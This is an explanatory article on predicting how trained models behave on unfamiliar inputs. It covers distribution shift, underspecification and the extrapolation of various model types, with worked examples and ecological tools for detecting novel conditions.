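# Predicting how a trained model will behave on unfamiliar inputs by plotting and inspecting it

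## What can a fitted model tell us about inputs it has never seen?

A predictive model is a rule for turning measurements into a prediction. For example, it might turn the temperature and depth of a patch of sea into an estimate of whale density, or the pixels of a photograph into a diagnosis. Researchers usually choose a general form for the rule, with adjustable numbers called parameters, and a computer sets those numbers so that the predictions match a collection of examples, the training data. Once the parameters are set, the rule is a *fitted model*, a function that takes an input and returns a prediction.

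People often use a fitted model somewhere other than where its training data came from. For example, ecologists built models of whale and dolphin density off the US east coast, then extended them across the western North Atlantic to help manage naval sonar exercises. Yates, Bouchet and colleagues describe this case and many others in *Outstanding Challenges in the Transferability of Ecological Models* (2018). Some transfers went well. Five years before anyone found the zebra mussel, an invasive shellfish, in the Great Lakes region, models had predicted that it would establish itself there. But tests across species and regions have shown no consistent pattern of success.

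An *environment* is a setting in which people use the model. It is described by the distribution of its inputs (how often each kind of input turns up) and the relation between those inputs and the correct answers. Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are *in-distribution*, and inputs from a different one are *out-of-distribution*. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the training environment and the new one. People usually check a model by scoring it on examples held back from training, but this covers only in-distribution inputs. *Inspection* means examining the fitted model itself, by plotting it, explaining its predictions or studying its internals. It is most appealing when there are no correct answers from the new environment yet to score the model against.

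### Changes in the inputs and changes in the relation

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the distribution of correct answers y for a given input x, p(y|x), stays the same. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the example of a business that uses socio-economic factors to make predictions about its customers, whose demographics change over the years. This is covariate shift if each kind of customer still behaves as before.

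A *change of relation*, which the machine-learning literature calls concept shift, alters p(y|x), so that an input which used to have one correct answer now has another. For example, *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that if a laboratory raises the threshold above which a measurement counts as positive, some positive cases become negative. Ecologists call this nonstationarity and expect it, because a species' response to its surroundings varies with population density and available food. Either kind of change can mean that a test result no longer predicts how a model will perform in later use. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) traces such failures to demographic change, new policies and new ways of measuring.

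The distinction between covariate shift and concept shift applies only within the support of the training distribution, which is roughly the region of inputs to which the distribution gives any probability. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the training environment's p(y|x) has no definite value outside that support, so we cannot say whether the relation between x and y has changed there. For this reason, formal definitions of covariate shift often require new inputs to lie within the training support. Chen and Xia instead pair new inputs with training inputs, mostly nearby ones, and compare the labels across each pair. This gives a usable measure of change but requires labelled data from both environments.

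*Extrapolation* means predicting at inputs that the training data do not cover. It includes *novel combinations*, where each feature's value lies within its training range but those values never occurred together.

### What the model will output, and whether it will be right

Someone about to use a model in a new environment wants to know what it will output there and whether those outputs will be correct. These questions need different evidence. The output depends only on the model and the input, so a computer can find the output for any particular input by running the model. Inspection is useful because the new inputs may not exist yet, and because there are too many possible inputs to try. Twenty features with ten values each, for example, make 10^20 combinations. An accurate plot or account of the model's mechanism covers a great many of them at once. Whether an output is correct also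 depends on the world, so examining the model alone can't establish it.

A small example makes the difference plain. Two thermometers hang side by side in a greenhouse, with readings x1 and x2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a model has to predict the air temperature. In training the two readings always agree. Consider every model of the form

f(x1, x2) = w·x1 + (1 − w)·x2.

When both readings equal t, the prediction is w·t + (1 − w)·t = t, whatever w is. So the model x1 (w = 1), the model x2 (w = 0) and the average (x1 + x2)/2 (w = 0.5) fit the training data and held-out data equally well, and collecting more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. But they give 1, 0 and 0.5 at the input (1, 0). The prediction at an input (a, b) is b + w·(a − b), so the models' predictions differ in proportion to the gap between the readings.

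Inspection shows how these models differ. We can read w off the formula, or plot the prediction as x1 varies with x2 held fixed, which is called a response curve. Either way, we learn exactly what the model will output at (1, 0), but not which output is correct. If the second thermometer has failed and reads zero, the model x1 is correct. If the first now hangs next to a heater, x2 is correct. If someone has moved the thermometers to opposite ends of the greenhouse and wants the mean temperature, the average may be best. The training data and the fitted models are identical in all three cases, so choosing between the models requires a measured temperature from the new environment or knowledge of what happened to the thermometers. A routine range check would not flag (1, 0), because each reading is ordinary on its own and only the combination is new.

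### Equally good fits and spurious cues

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues made this problem a central topic in machine learning with *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022; preprint 2020). They call the full procedure of training and validating a model a "pipeline", and a pipeline is *underspecified* when it can return many distinct models with equally strong test performance. The greenhouse pipeline is underspecified because any value of w would pass.

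One of their illustrations is the standard model of an epidemic, in which infections at first grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which one infected person infects others and D is the average length of an infection. Early case counts therefore determine this difference, but not β and D individually. For example, growth of 0.2 per day fits both β = 0.4 with 5-day infections and β = 0.25 with 20-day infections. Although the early data can't distinguish these two cases, the model predicts that about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and about 48% in the second.

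Changing only a neural network's random seed, the number from which a computer derives the starting parameters and the order of the training examples, often changes how the network behaves on unfamiliar inputs. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, each with a different seed. The copies performed almost equally well on ordinary test photographs but differed more on corrupted ones. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports a starker case in speech recognition. Across six seeds, the word error rate varied by 0.04 percentage points on held-back recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings. A seed's score on LibriSpeech did not predict its behaviour on Common Voice. Three runs of a system with a decoder four times as large showed the same pattern,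 with spreads of 0.06 and 2.66 points. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulation to work out how much more evidence researchers need, given such variation, to claim that one model beats another.

These results are the main reason to hope that inspection can help. If models with the same score behave differently on other inputs, their fitted functions must differ, and a good enough examination could find the difference. Whether existing methods are good enough has to be tested.

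The models often differ in how much they rely on a *spurious cue*, a feature that goes with the correct answer in the training data but not in the new environment. D'Amour and colleagues mention the ink marks that appear beside some skin lesions in medical photographs. A classifier can score well by detecting the ink, then do badly at a clinic where doctors don't mark the skin. The problem persists in larger models. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title after testing how much 194 public image-text models rely on backgrounds, accompanying objects and demographic attributes.

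A spurious cue can do harm even without underspecification. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a synthetic example in which each environment has its own value of a number E. A cause c has variance E², and the answer y is c plus noise of variance E². A further feature s is a consequence of the answer, equal to y plus noise of variance 1. In an environment where E = 3, a least-squares fit of y on c and s gives c a weight of 1/(1 + E²) = 0.1 and s a weight of E²/(1 + E²) = 0.9. This model's mean squared error is 0.9, against 9 for a model that uses only c. If both models are then used unchanged in an environment where E = 0.1, the first has an error of 0.81 and the second has an error of 0.01.

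Here the training data do favour one model, but it is the wrong one to use in a new environment. D'Amour and colleagues treat this kind of structural mismatch between environments as a different failure from underspecification. Someone inspecting the model would easily find the weight of 0.9 on s. To recognise it as a danger, they would also need to know two facts about the world: that s is an effect of y, and that E is about to fall.

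### What is known about the new inputs

How much we can establish in advance also depends on what data we have from the new environment. Yu and colleagues sort evaluation methods by whether test data are unavailable, available without labels, or available with labels. Claims about inspection should be sorted the same way, because a method that requires the new inputs can't be used to make a forecast without them.

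Sometimes the analyst *knows nothing about the new inputs* and must guess from the model and the training data which regions of input space will matter. Conversation with a language model is close to this case. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* observes that past conversations are not enough to identify the process that will produce a user's next message, which depends on the model's replies, the interface and the user's own choices.

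Analysts often have the new inputs but not their labels. A hospital may have its own scans without confirmed diagnoses, and climate projections for a valley may be available decades before any plant has responded to that climate. *ODP-Bench* (2025) formally defines the task as predicting a given model's performance from labelled validation data and an unlabelled set of new inputs. Having the real inputs lets the analyst run the model on them and map where conditions are novel. Yates and colleagues caution that such maps show where the environment departs from the training range but cannot be used to predict how a species will respond there.

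Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved a limit on predicting accuracy from unlabelled data. Even if an analyst knows the training distribution of inputs and answers exactly, and the new distribution of inputs exactly, the classifier's accuracy on the new distribution is not always determined. Without restrictions on the classifier, it is determined only if the assumptions about the shift determine a unique p(y|x) there. Suppose half the patients in the training data are ill, and 90% of ill patients cough, as do 30% of well ones. A model that predicts illness for anyone who coughs is right 80% of the time. At a new clinic, the share of coughing patients rises from 60% to 78%. If this is covariate shift, patients with a cough are as likely to be ill as before, as are patients without one, and accuracy falls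 to about 78%. If instead an outbreak has raised the share of ill patients to 80%, and the ill and the well each cough as often as before, accuracy rises to 86%. The model and the unlabelled data are the same in both cases. Garg and colleagues also offer a practical estimator that did well on many benchmarks, but they say that it too must fail on some shifts.

If labelled new inputs are available, one can measure the model's error on them directly. Inspection is then needed only to explain the error or to judge whether it will recur in the next environment. Yates and colleagues hold that true validation is possible only with independent data. For forecasts, those data do not exist yet, so ecologists sometimes test a model on the past instead, using museum records or fossils, though these collections are biased.

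### Prediction as the test of an interpretation

An explanation of a model can look convincing yet be useless once the inputs change. Several position papers from 2026 therefore argue that researchers should judge an interpretation by what it predicts. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask that interpretations be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Their central example has the same structure as the greenhouse example. A translation system must choose a grammatical gender in Spanish, and in its toy training data every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. A researcher finds a unit in the network that drives the masculine form. The unit may respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to males, which would not. Both readings fit all the training data and make different predictions only for inputs such as a female doctor. Lee and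 colleagues rate four common families of methods, including attention maps and probes (simple models trained to read a quantity from a network's internal activity), and find that none currently meets all three standards.

In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe a fair test of an interpretation, in which the experimenter should first use it to predict when the model will succeed, then shift the inputs so that the supposed mechanism still applies but competing shortcuts fail. They warn that explanations checked only on the data that produced them can give an illusion of understanding. A checklist for authors in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) similarly includes whether the claims are falsifiable and whether anyone has tested the explanation against the model's behaviour.

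Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, put more weight on stating the scope of a claim. If a text's sentiment and topic always vary together in the available data, no method can establish that a network represents them separately. If changing a network's internal activity makes it refuse harmful requests, the experiment supports a claim about the prompts tested, but does not show how the network will respond to new tricks for getting round the refusal.

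Researchers disagree about whether it is enough to predict a model's behavior without explaining it. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained networks on data that fit two rules equally well. They accept any internal sign that predicts which rule a network will follow, even if the sign isn't part of the cause. Joshi and colleagues respond to this general attitude by arguing that a proxy needs an explanation of when it should keep working. Biderman and colleagues consider successful prediction necessary but not sufficient for understanding, because a curve fitted to past training runs may predict well without explaining anything. A reliable forecast is useful to someone deciding whether to move a model to a new environment, even without an explanation. But its reliability has only been shown in past environments, and the new one may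 differ from them.

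## How do different kinds of model behave outside their training data?

The form of a model, meaning the family of functions it belongs to, often determines how its predictions continue beyond the training data. You can usually work this out with a line or two of algebra before plotting anything. Suppose the training data follow y = 2x, with x spread evenly from 0 to 10, and we want a prediction at x = 15. Every kind of model below can fit these data closely, yet their predictions at 15 range from about 1 to more than 30. The correct answer is 30 if the relation continues and 20 if it levels off at x = 10, and the form of the model doesn't affect which is true.

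### Linear models, polynomials and splines

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results to a constant. With one feature, it is f(x) = a + bx. Least squares gives a = 0 and b = 2 here, so f(15) = 30. Each additional unit of x adds 2 to the prediction, however far x is from the data.

A linear model is linear only in the features the analyst supplies, so changing from a linear to a logarithmic scale changes the extrapolation. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) compares y = x² with y = 4^(x−1). The two curves meet at x = 1 and x = 2 and stay close in between, but at x = 10 they reach 100 and 262,144. A straight line fitted to log y against log x continues as a power of x, whereas one fitted to log y against x continues as an exponential. When both were fitted to noisy data from x² between x = 1 and x = 2, the power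 fit had an average error of 1.0% in that range and 3.2% between 2 and 10. The exponential fit's average error was 3.2% in the first range and more than 9,999% in the second.

A polynomial adds terms in x², x³ and so on. If the data lie exactly on a line, the extra terms get coefficients of zero and the prediction is still 30. Noise gives them small non-zero coefficients, whose effect grows quickly outside the data. For example, the cubic 2x + 0.1(4u³ − 3u), where u = (x − 5)/5, stays within 0.1 of the line throughout the training range (u = −1 to u = 1) but gives 32.6 at x = 15 (u = 2). A polynomial of degree 9 can stay just as close to the line in the training range and miss it by about 7,000 at x = 15.

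A spline joins several polynomials end to end, at points called knots, so that the curve stays smooth. Beyond the last knot, the last polynomial continues, so an ordinary cubic spline extrapolates like a cubic. A *natural* cubic spline is constrained to be straight beyond the outermost knots. It also gives 30 at x = 15 on exact data. With noisy data, its final slope depends mostly on the last few points. For example, a spline that reaches 20 at x = 10 with a slope of 2.3 gives 20 + 5 × 2.3 = 31.5 at x = 15.

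### Regression trees and their ensembles

A regression tree sorts inputs into groups, called leaves, using a series of tests such as "is x above 8?". It predicts the average training answer in the leaf where the input lands. If the last leaf holds the training points from x = 8 to x = 10, their average is 18. Inputs of 15 and 1,500 pass the same tests as an input of 9, so the tree predicts 18 for all three. A narrower last leaf would bring the prediction closer to 20, the largest training answer, but never above it.

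A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, each fitted to a random resample of the data. Each tree's prediction is itself an average of training answers, so the forest can't predict a value outside their range. According to *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020), the forest's extrapolated value is close to that of the nearest training points.

A boosted model adds its trees together, and each new tree corrects the remaining error of the sum. If one feature moves out of range while the others stay fixed, the sum still becomes constant. Zurell, Elith and Schröder (2012), in *Predicting to new environments*, saw boosted trees hold their last value where a spline model continued its trend. But at a new combination of feature values, the sum can exceed every training answer. Suppose the training inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) have answers 0, 1 and 1. Boosted trees that each split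 on one feature learn to add 1 for each feature that equals 1, so they predict 2 at (1, 1), where a forest can't predict more than 1.

*TabularMath* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested many kinds of model on tables of exact calculations, made by turning mathematics problems into programs. The models were trained on rows with the smallest answers and tested on the fifth of rows with the largest. With 102 training rows per table, four tree ensembles gave the right whole-number answer for at most 0.2% of held-out rows, averaged over 100 tables of school-level problems. Degree-2 polynomials were right for 38.0%, and a search for short formulas was right for 76.1%. Cheng and colleagues say the trees failed because they cannot predict above the largest training answer. That limit strictly applies to the random forest. The three boosted ensembles could in principle exceed it, since most held-out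 rows were new combinations of inputs with each main input inside its training range, but in practice they did no better than the random forest.

One remedy is to fit a line in each leaf instead of taking an average, which would give 30 in the worked example. *Progression* (Buriticá and Engelke, 2024) uses the forest inside the data and, near the edge, switches to a simple, nearly linear relation between transformed versions of x and y. The extrapolation comes from an assumption about the edge of the data rather than from the trees.

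### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process starts with a *prior mean* m, which is its prediction in the absence of data, and a *kernel* k, a function that sets how strongly the values at two inputs are related. After fitting, the prediction has the form

f(x) = m + α₁k(x, x₁) + … + αₙk(x, xₙ),

where x₁ to xₙ are the training inputs and the α's are fixed numbers. A common choice of kernel is exp(−d²/2l²), where d is the distance between the two inputs and l is a setting called the length-scale. Every kernel value shrinks towards zero as x moves away from the data, so f(x) returns to m.

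The length-scale l controls how soon this happens. With only the last training point (x = 10, y = 20) and m = 0, the prediction at x = 15 is 20·exp(−25/(2l²)), which is 0.9 for l = 2 and 12.1 for l = 5. If m is instead 10, the average training answer, the prediction for l = 2 is 10.4. A fit to the whole line combines many such terms and may keep rising for a while past x = 10, but it also eventually approaches m.

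The same drift can occur in a gap between training points. *Gaussian Process with dissolution spline kernel* (2024) describes a model of how much of a drug has dissolved over time. Without the measurements at times 30 and 40, the fitted curve sagged towards its prior mean of zero and no longer rose steadily.

In *Stationarity without mean reversion in improper Gaussian processes*, Ambrogioni (2023) shows that this return to the prior mean happens with every kernel that depends only on the difference between inputs and decays fast enough to have a finite integral. He considers it a poor default because, if a child has very high grades in primary school, it is safer to expect good grades at college than the population average. He constructs kernels that do not revert. The simplest is minus the distance between two inputs, and it would give a prediction of 20 at x = 15. His kernels also did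 much better than the standard ones at forecasting stock prices.

### ReLU networks far from the origin

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units. In a *ReLU network*, each hidden unit computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant called a bias, and outputs max(0, z). With one feature and one hidden layer, each unit's output is therefore flat on one side of a single kink and sloped on the other. The network adds up these pieces, so its output is a straight line beyond the outermost kink. If that line passes through 20 at x = 10, the network predicts 30 at x = 15 with a slope of 2, and 29 with a slope of 1.8.

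This argument shows that a ReLU network's predictions must eventually follow a straight line, but not that they do so near the data. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by studying predictions along a ray from the origin, at inputs tv where v is a fixed direction and t grows. It proves that, for a network with one hidden layer trained with squared error, the slope along the ray approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network trained in infinitely small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the predictions became almost straight immediately outside the data, and straight-line fits explained more than 99% of their variation.

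Networks of this kind therefore extrapolate badly when the true relation is curved. Xu and colleagues found large errors for quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They also proved that, with enough data, such a network learns a linear relation correctly everywhere if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. The worked example doesn't meet this condition because its training inputs include no negative x, so the theorem does not guarantee the prediction of 30.

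Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, state more generally that for the extrapolation to be exact, the true relation must consist of straight pieces and the training data must include every kink. A ReLU network can learn |x| from data on both sides of zero and extend it correctly. But training on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth isn't enough to predict the other forty-seven.

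Rocha and colleagues also compared units of different shapes by training networks on y = x² between −3 and 3. Sigmoid units level off in both directions, and the network built from them did the same, near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU units, which are common in modern language models, are flat on one side and rise in a straight line on the other. The fitted GELU network contained units facing both ways, so it grew without limit in both directions. At x = 200 it gave about 1,100 instead of 40,000. Of 15 such networks, 14 behaved like this.

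### Why other networks drift to a constant

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that a network's predictions often approach the *optimal constant solution* as inputs become less like the training data. This seems to contradict Xu and colleagues. The optimal constant solution is the single prediction that would minimise the training loss if the network ignored its input. For squared error, it is the average training answer, which would be 10 in the worked example. For a classifier, it is the frequency of each class in the training data.

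Their evidence comes from eight datasets of images and text. The shifts included added noise, blurring, sketches in place of photographs, and reviews by new users. To measure the size of each shift, they trained a second model to distinguish the new inputs from the training inputs. The more easily it could tell them apart, the closer the original network's predictions came to the constant.

Kang and colleagues traced the effect through the layers. Each layer's weights respond strongly to a limited set of activation patterns, and unfamiliar inputs match those patterns less well. The signal from the input shrinks as it passes through the later layers, until the biases largely determine the output. When the researchers set the activations at a late layer to zero, so that only the later biases mattered, the output was close to the optimal constant.

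The two results are compatible because "far from the training data" means something different in each. Take a ReLU network with no biases except a constant b added at the end, the form that Kang and colleagues analyse mathematically. For positive t, max(0, tz) = t·max(0, z), so multiplying the input by t multiplies the output of every layer by t. Along any ray, the network is therefore

f(tv) = t·g(v) + b,

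where g(v) is the part of the output that depends on the direction. An unfamiliar direction often makes g(v) small, which leaves the output near b. As t grows, the same output changes along a straight line with slope g(v). With b = 10 and g(v) = 0.05, for example, the output is 10.05 at t = 1 and 60 at t = 1,000. Blurring or rotating a photograph changes the direction but keeps the pixel values in their usual range. Xu and colleagues instead increased t. Kang and colleagues' mathematical analysis limits inputs to length 1, so it excludes the case that Xu and colleagues studied.

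| | Xu and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Fully connected ReLU networks that predict a number | Deep image and text networks, mostly classifiers |
| Inputs | Further out along a ray | Unfamiliar in content, with many dimensions |
| Usual behaviour | Prediction follows a straight line | Prediction approaches a constant |

The drift is only a tendency. Kang and colleagues found that it failed for images of digits altered to fool the network, and for a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Blurring the faces moved the age estimates towards the constant, but adding speckled noise moved them away from it, towards older ages. The researchers suggest that the network may have learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

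Designers can use the drift where it holds. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for choosing any given label is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, which is below the 0 for abstaining, so a network that reverts to the averages will abstain. These networks abstained more often as the shift grew, whereas ordinary classifiers almost never abstained.

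### Normalisation and pretraining

Layer normalisation can change how a network behaves far from its training data. It takes the activations in a layer, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If a very large input multiplies all the activations by roughly the same factor, the division cancels that factor. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, one such layer anywhere in the network keeps the expected output within a finite bound for every input. Without it, some training sets produce outputs that grow without limit. The guarantee depends on the training process as well as the network's design, because other parameter settings can fit the training data equally well and exceed any given bound.

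In experiments on straight-line data, networks with layer normalisation soon levelled off beyond the training range, while the plain ReLU network continued the line. Levelling off would be a mistake if y = 2x still held at 15, but it helped on real data. Ziomek and colleagues trained models to predict a measure of structural difference for proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, then tested them on larger proteins. The normalised networks explained 50% of the variation in that measure among the larger proteins, compared with 31% for the plain network and 27% for boosted trees. On proteins in the training size range, all the models explained between 58% and 61%.

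According to Rocha and colleagues, normalisation, the number of input dimensions and the upper limit of 1 on a classifier's output probabilities help explain why some networks diverge and others settle. Normalisation can't be the whole explanation, because Kang and colleagues saw similar shrinking signals in networks without it. Rocha and colleagues add that drift to a constant may be the more dangerous failure, since a plausible middling prediction attracts less suspicion than an absurdly large one.

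Architecture is an even weaker guide for models pretrained on many other datasets. Aguilar and colleagues found that TabPFN, a pretrained network that takes a whole training table as part of its input, kept its predictions within the range of the training answers. Cheng and colleagues tested two versions above that range. Version 2 did worse than a constant equal to the average held-out answer on the typical table, but version 2.5 followed the trend, explaining 76% of the variation. Version 2.5 gave the exact answer only 7.8% of the time, and sixteen times as much data raised this by 0.4 percentage points.

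### Truncating and clamping

Software can also override a model's own extrapolation. A guide from GBIF, an international network for biodiversity data, describes two ways to do this in models of where a species can live. *Truncating* treats all conditions outside the training range as unsuitable. *Clamping* replaces an input value outside the range with the nearest value inside it, so more extreme conditions get the same prediction as the edge of the range.

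In the worked example, clamping makes the linear model give f(10) = 20 instead of 30. It has no effect on the tree, which still gives 18, and it stops the Gaussian process from drifting back to its prior mean. Truncation gives 0 for every model, or no prediction if the software leaves out inputs outside the training range. Buriticá and Engelke report that researchers who model insurance losses and fire risk under climate change often use a constant beyond the largest observation or exclude inputs outside the range. Zurell and colleagues mention the gentler option of making the predicted probability of finding a species fall gradually to zero outside the observed conditions.

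Each override is an assumption about the world. GBIF's guide warns that clamping may underestimate how far a species could spread. Truncation would be badly wrong for a species that thrives in conditions slightly warmer than any in the data. Anyone forecasting a model's output therefore has to know whether the software applies one of these rules. The rules usually act on one feature at a time, so they leave new combinations of familiar values, such as the greenhouse readings (1, 0), unchanged.

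### What the form of a model leaves open

Aguilar and colleagues put a limit on how well data from inside the training range can show how the true relation continues outside it. Suppose two candidate relations differ inside that range by about a tenth of the noise in each measurement. With 100 measurements there, no test can identify the true relation more than about 69% of the time under both candidates. Measurements just outside the range can be much more informative if the candidates diverge quickly there.

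You can't tell from a model's form which of several correlated features it uses, as with the two thermometers. Suppose the worked example has a second feature z that equals x in every training row. At x = 15 and z = 5, a tree that splits on x still predicts 18, while one that splits on z predicts about 10, the average answer near z = 5, even though both trees follow the same rule. Clamping x to 10 doesn't resolve the difference, because the combination (10, 5) isn't in the training data either.

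For a simple model, the fitting method sometimes determines the prediction. *Ridge regression*, which fits a linear model with a penalty on the squares of its weights, shares the weight equally between two identical features, so with a very small penalty it gives 15 + 5 = 20. A flexible network has no such simple rule and can use x in one region and z in another. Xu and colleagues point out that if camels appear only in deserts in the training photographs, some combinations of features are missing, so the data don't cover every direction and the guarantee of correct linear extrapolation doesn't apply. Finding out whether a particular network relies on the camel or the sand requires examining the fitted network or testing it on images that show one without the other.

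## How can one tell where the model will be extrapolating?

A model's form largely determines its predictions outside the training data, but an analyst still has to find out which new inputs lie outside it. Ecologists have developed several ways to do this by comparing the new inputs with the training inputs. These methods require no correct answers from the new environment, and most don't use the fitted model either. Ecologists' inputs usually describe conditions at particular places, so the result is often a map showing where conditions are novel.

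### Checking the range of each variable

Elith, Kearney and Phillips (2010), in *The art of modelling range-shifting species*, introduced the *multivariate environmental similarity surface*, or MESS, and built it into MaxEnt, a popular program for modelling where species live. MESS gives each variable a score and then takes the lowest one. Let p be the new value of a variable, min and max its smallest and largest training values, and q the percentage of training values below p. *Calculate Multivariate Environmental Similarity*, a software version of the method, distinguishes four cases:

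| Position of the new value | Score |
|---|---|
| Below all the training values (q = 0) | 100 × (p − min)/(max − min) |
| In their lower half (0 < q ≤ 50) | 2q |
| In their upper half (50 < q < 100) | 2 × (100 − q) |
| Above all of them (q = 100) | 100 × (max − p)/(max − min) |

A variable's score is 100 at the median of its training values, falls to about 0 at either edge of their range, and is negative beyond it. If the training temperatures run from 5 to 15 degrees, a site at 18 degrees has a temperature score of 100 × (15 − 18)/10 = −30. If 20% of the training sites are drier than this one, its rainfall score is 40. The site's MESS value is the lower of the two scores, −30. A companion map shows which variable produced the lowest score at each site.

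Elith and colleagues tried MESS on the cane toad, which has been spreading across Australia since people introduced it in 1935. They fitted 24 models to climate data and projected them into a much warmer climate. All the projections required some extrapolation, and models trained on sites where surveyors had recorded no toads required the most, because those sites covered little of the continent. Scores on held-back data could not replace the MESS map, because across the 24 models they correlated only weakly (at most 0.3 in size) with three measures of how well the projections matched a separate model based on the toad's physiology. Elith and colleagues used MESS to choose where to examine the models more closely.

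MESS scores each variable separately, so it can't detect a new combination of familiar values. Suppose the two greenhouse thermometers always agreed in training, with readings spread evenly from 0 to 1. At the input (0.9, 0.1), 90% of the training values of x1 are below 0.9 and 10% of those of x2 are below 0.1, so both variables score 20. The familiar input (0.9, 0.9) also scores 20. Elith and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for separate tests of whether the correlations between variables have changed.

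### Marking the combinations that occurred

MESS in effect draws a box around the training data and treats everything inside it as familiar. Zurell and colleagues proposed the *environmental overlap mask* to find the empty parts of the box. It works as follows:

1. Divide the training range of each variable into equal intervals, called bins. The default is five.
2. Treat every combination of bins as a cell, and mark the cells that contain at least one training sample.
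3. Use the same bins to find the cell of each new input.
4. Flag the input as novel if its cell is unmarked, or if any of its values lies outside the training range.

In the greenhouse example, dividing each thermometer's range into five bins gives 25 cells, and the training data occupy only the five on the diagonal. The mask therefore flags (0.9, 0.1), which falls in an empty cell. With one bin per variable, there would be only one cell, and the mask would flag the inputs that have a negative MESS value.

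The bin edges are arbitrary, which can affect whether the mask flags a point near them. For example, it flags (0.61, 0.59), where the readings differ by 0.02 but fall on opposite sides of the edge at 0.6, and passes (0.59, 0.41), where they differ by 0.18 but both fall in the middle bin.

The bigger problem is the number of cells. Six variables with five bins each, the setting Zurell and colleagues used for black grouse in Switzerland, make 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. A training set of 1,000 samples can occupy at most 1,000 of them, or 6.4%. If the new inputs fell evenly across the cells, the mask would flag at least 93.6% of those inputs. Using two bins per variable reduces the number of cells to 64, but each cell then spans half the range of every variable and can hide large gaps in the training data.

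Real inputs don't fall evenly across the cells, because environmental variables are correlated. Many of the empty cells represent conditions that don't occur anywhere, such as a hot summer on a glacier, and leaving them unmarked does no harm. But with this many cells, some will be empty only because the sample was small. An input in one of those cells looks the same on the mask as an input far from all the data.

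### Measuring distance from the training data

A distance measures how novel an input is instead of giving a yes or no. Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber (2014), in *Here be dragons*, developed a tool called ExDet that measures novelty in range and novelty in combination separately. For range, it adds up how far each variable lies outside its training range, as a fraction of that range. A site that is 30% beyond the temperature range and 20% beyond the rainfall range gets −0.5. MESS would give it −30, the same as a site that is 30% beyond the temperature range alone.

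For inputs inside all the ranges, ExDet uses the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a point is from the average training input after allowing for the correlations between variables. If m is the average training input and S is the matrix of the variables' variances and covariances, the squared distance is

D² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m).

For two variables with correlation r, measured in standard deviations from their averages as z1 and z2, this becomes

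D² = (z1² − 2r·z1·z2 + z2²)/(1 − r²).

Suppose two less reliable thermometers have a correlation of 0.9. When both readings are 1.5 standard deviations above average, D² = 0.45/0.19, so D is about 1.5. When one is 1.5 above and the other 1.5 below, D² = 8.55/0.19 = 45, so D is about 6.7. ExDet compares these distances with the largest one in the training data, and a ratio above 1 indicates a novel combination. If the largest training distance is 3, only the second input is novel. (Thermometers that always agree have r = 1, and the formula would divide by zero.)

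ExDet also identifies the variable whose removal would reduce the distance most, so the analyst knows where to look in the model. Anyone with two sets of climate maps can run the method using *r.exdet*, a tool in the free mapping program GRASS. An example in the tool's manual compares South Africa with Australia, the reference, on rainfall and temperature in the most extreme months. An ecologist could run the same comparison before using a model of an Australian plant in South Africa.

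The Mahalanobis distance treats the training data as a single oval cloud. If half the training sites are on a cold plateau and half on a warm coast, a site with conditions midway between them has a distance of zero, although no training data are near it. *dsmextra*, a software package for wildlife surveys, therefore reports the percentage of training data near each new input alongside the ExDet results.

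### The area of applicability

Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, also measure distance to nearby data, but they take the fitted model into account. They first put all the variables on a common scale by dividing by their standard deviations. They then multiply each variable by its importance to the model, for example the increase in error when someone randomly shuffles that variable's values. Their *dissimilarity index* for a new input is

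DI = (distance to the nearest training point) / (average distance between pairs of training points).

An index of 0 means the input matches a training point on every variable the model uses. An index above 1 means the input is further from its nearest training point than two training points are from each other on average.

The cut-off comes from *cross-validation*, in which the analyst divides the training data into parts called folds and predicts each fold with a model fitted to the others. For every training point, Meyer and Pebesma calculate the index using only points from other folds. The cut-off is the largest of these values, excluding outliers. New inputs at or below it form the *area of applicability*, where the model's average error should be similar to its cross-validation error.

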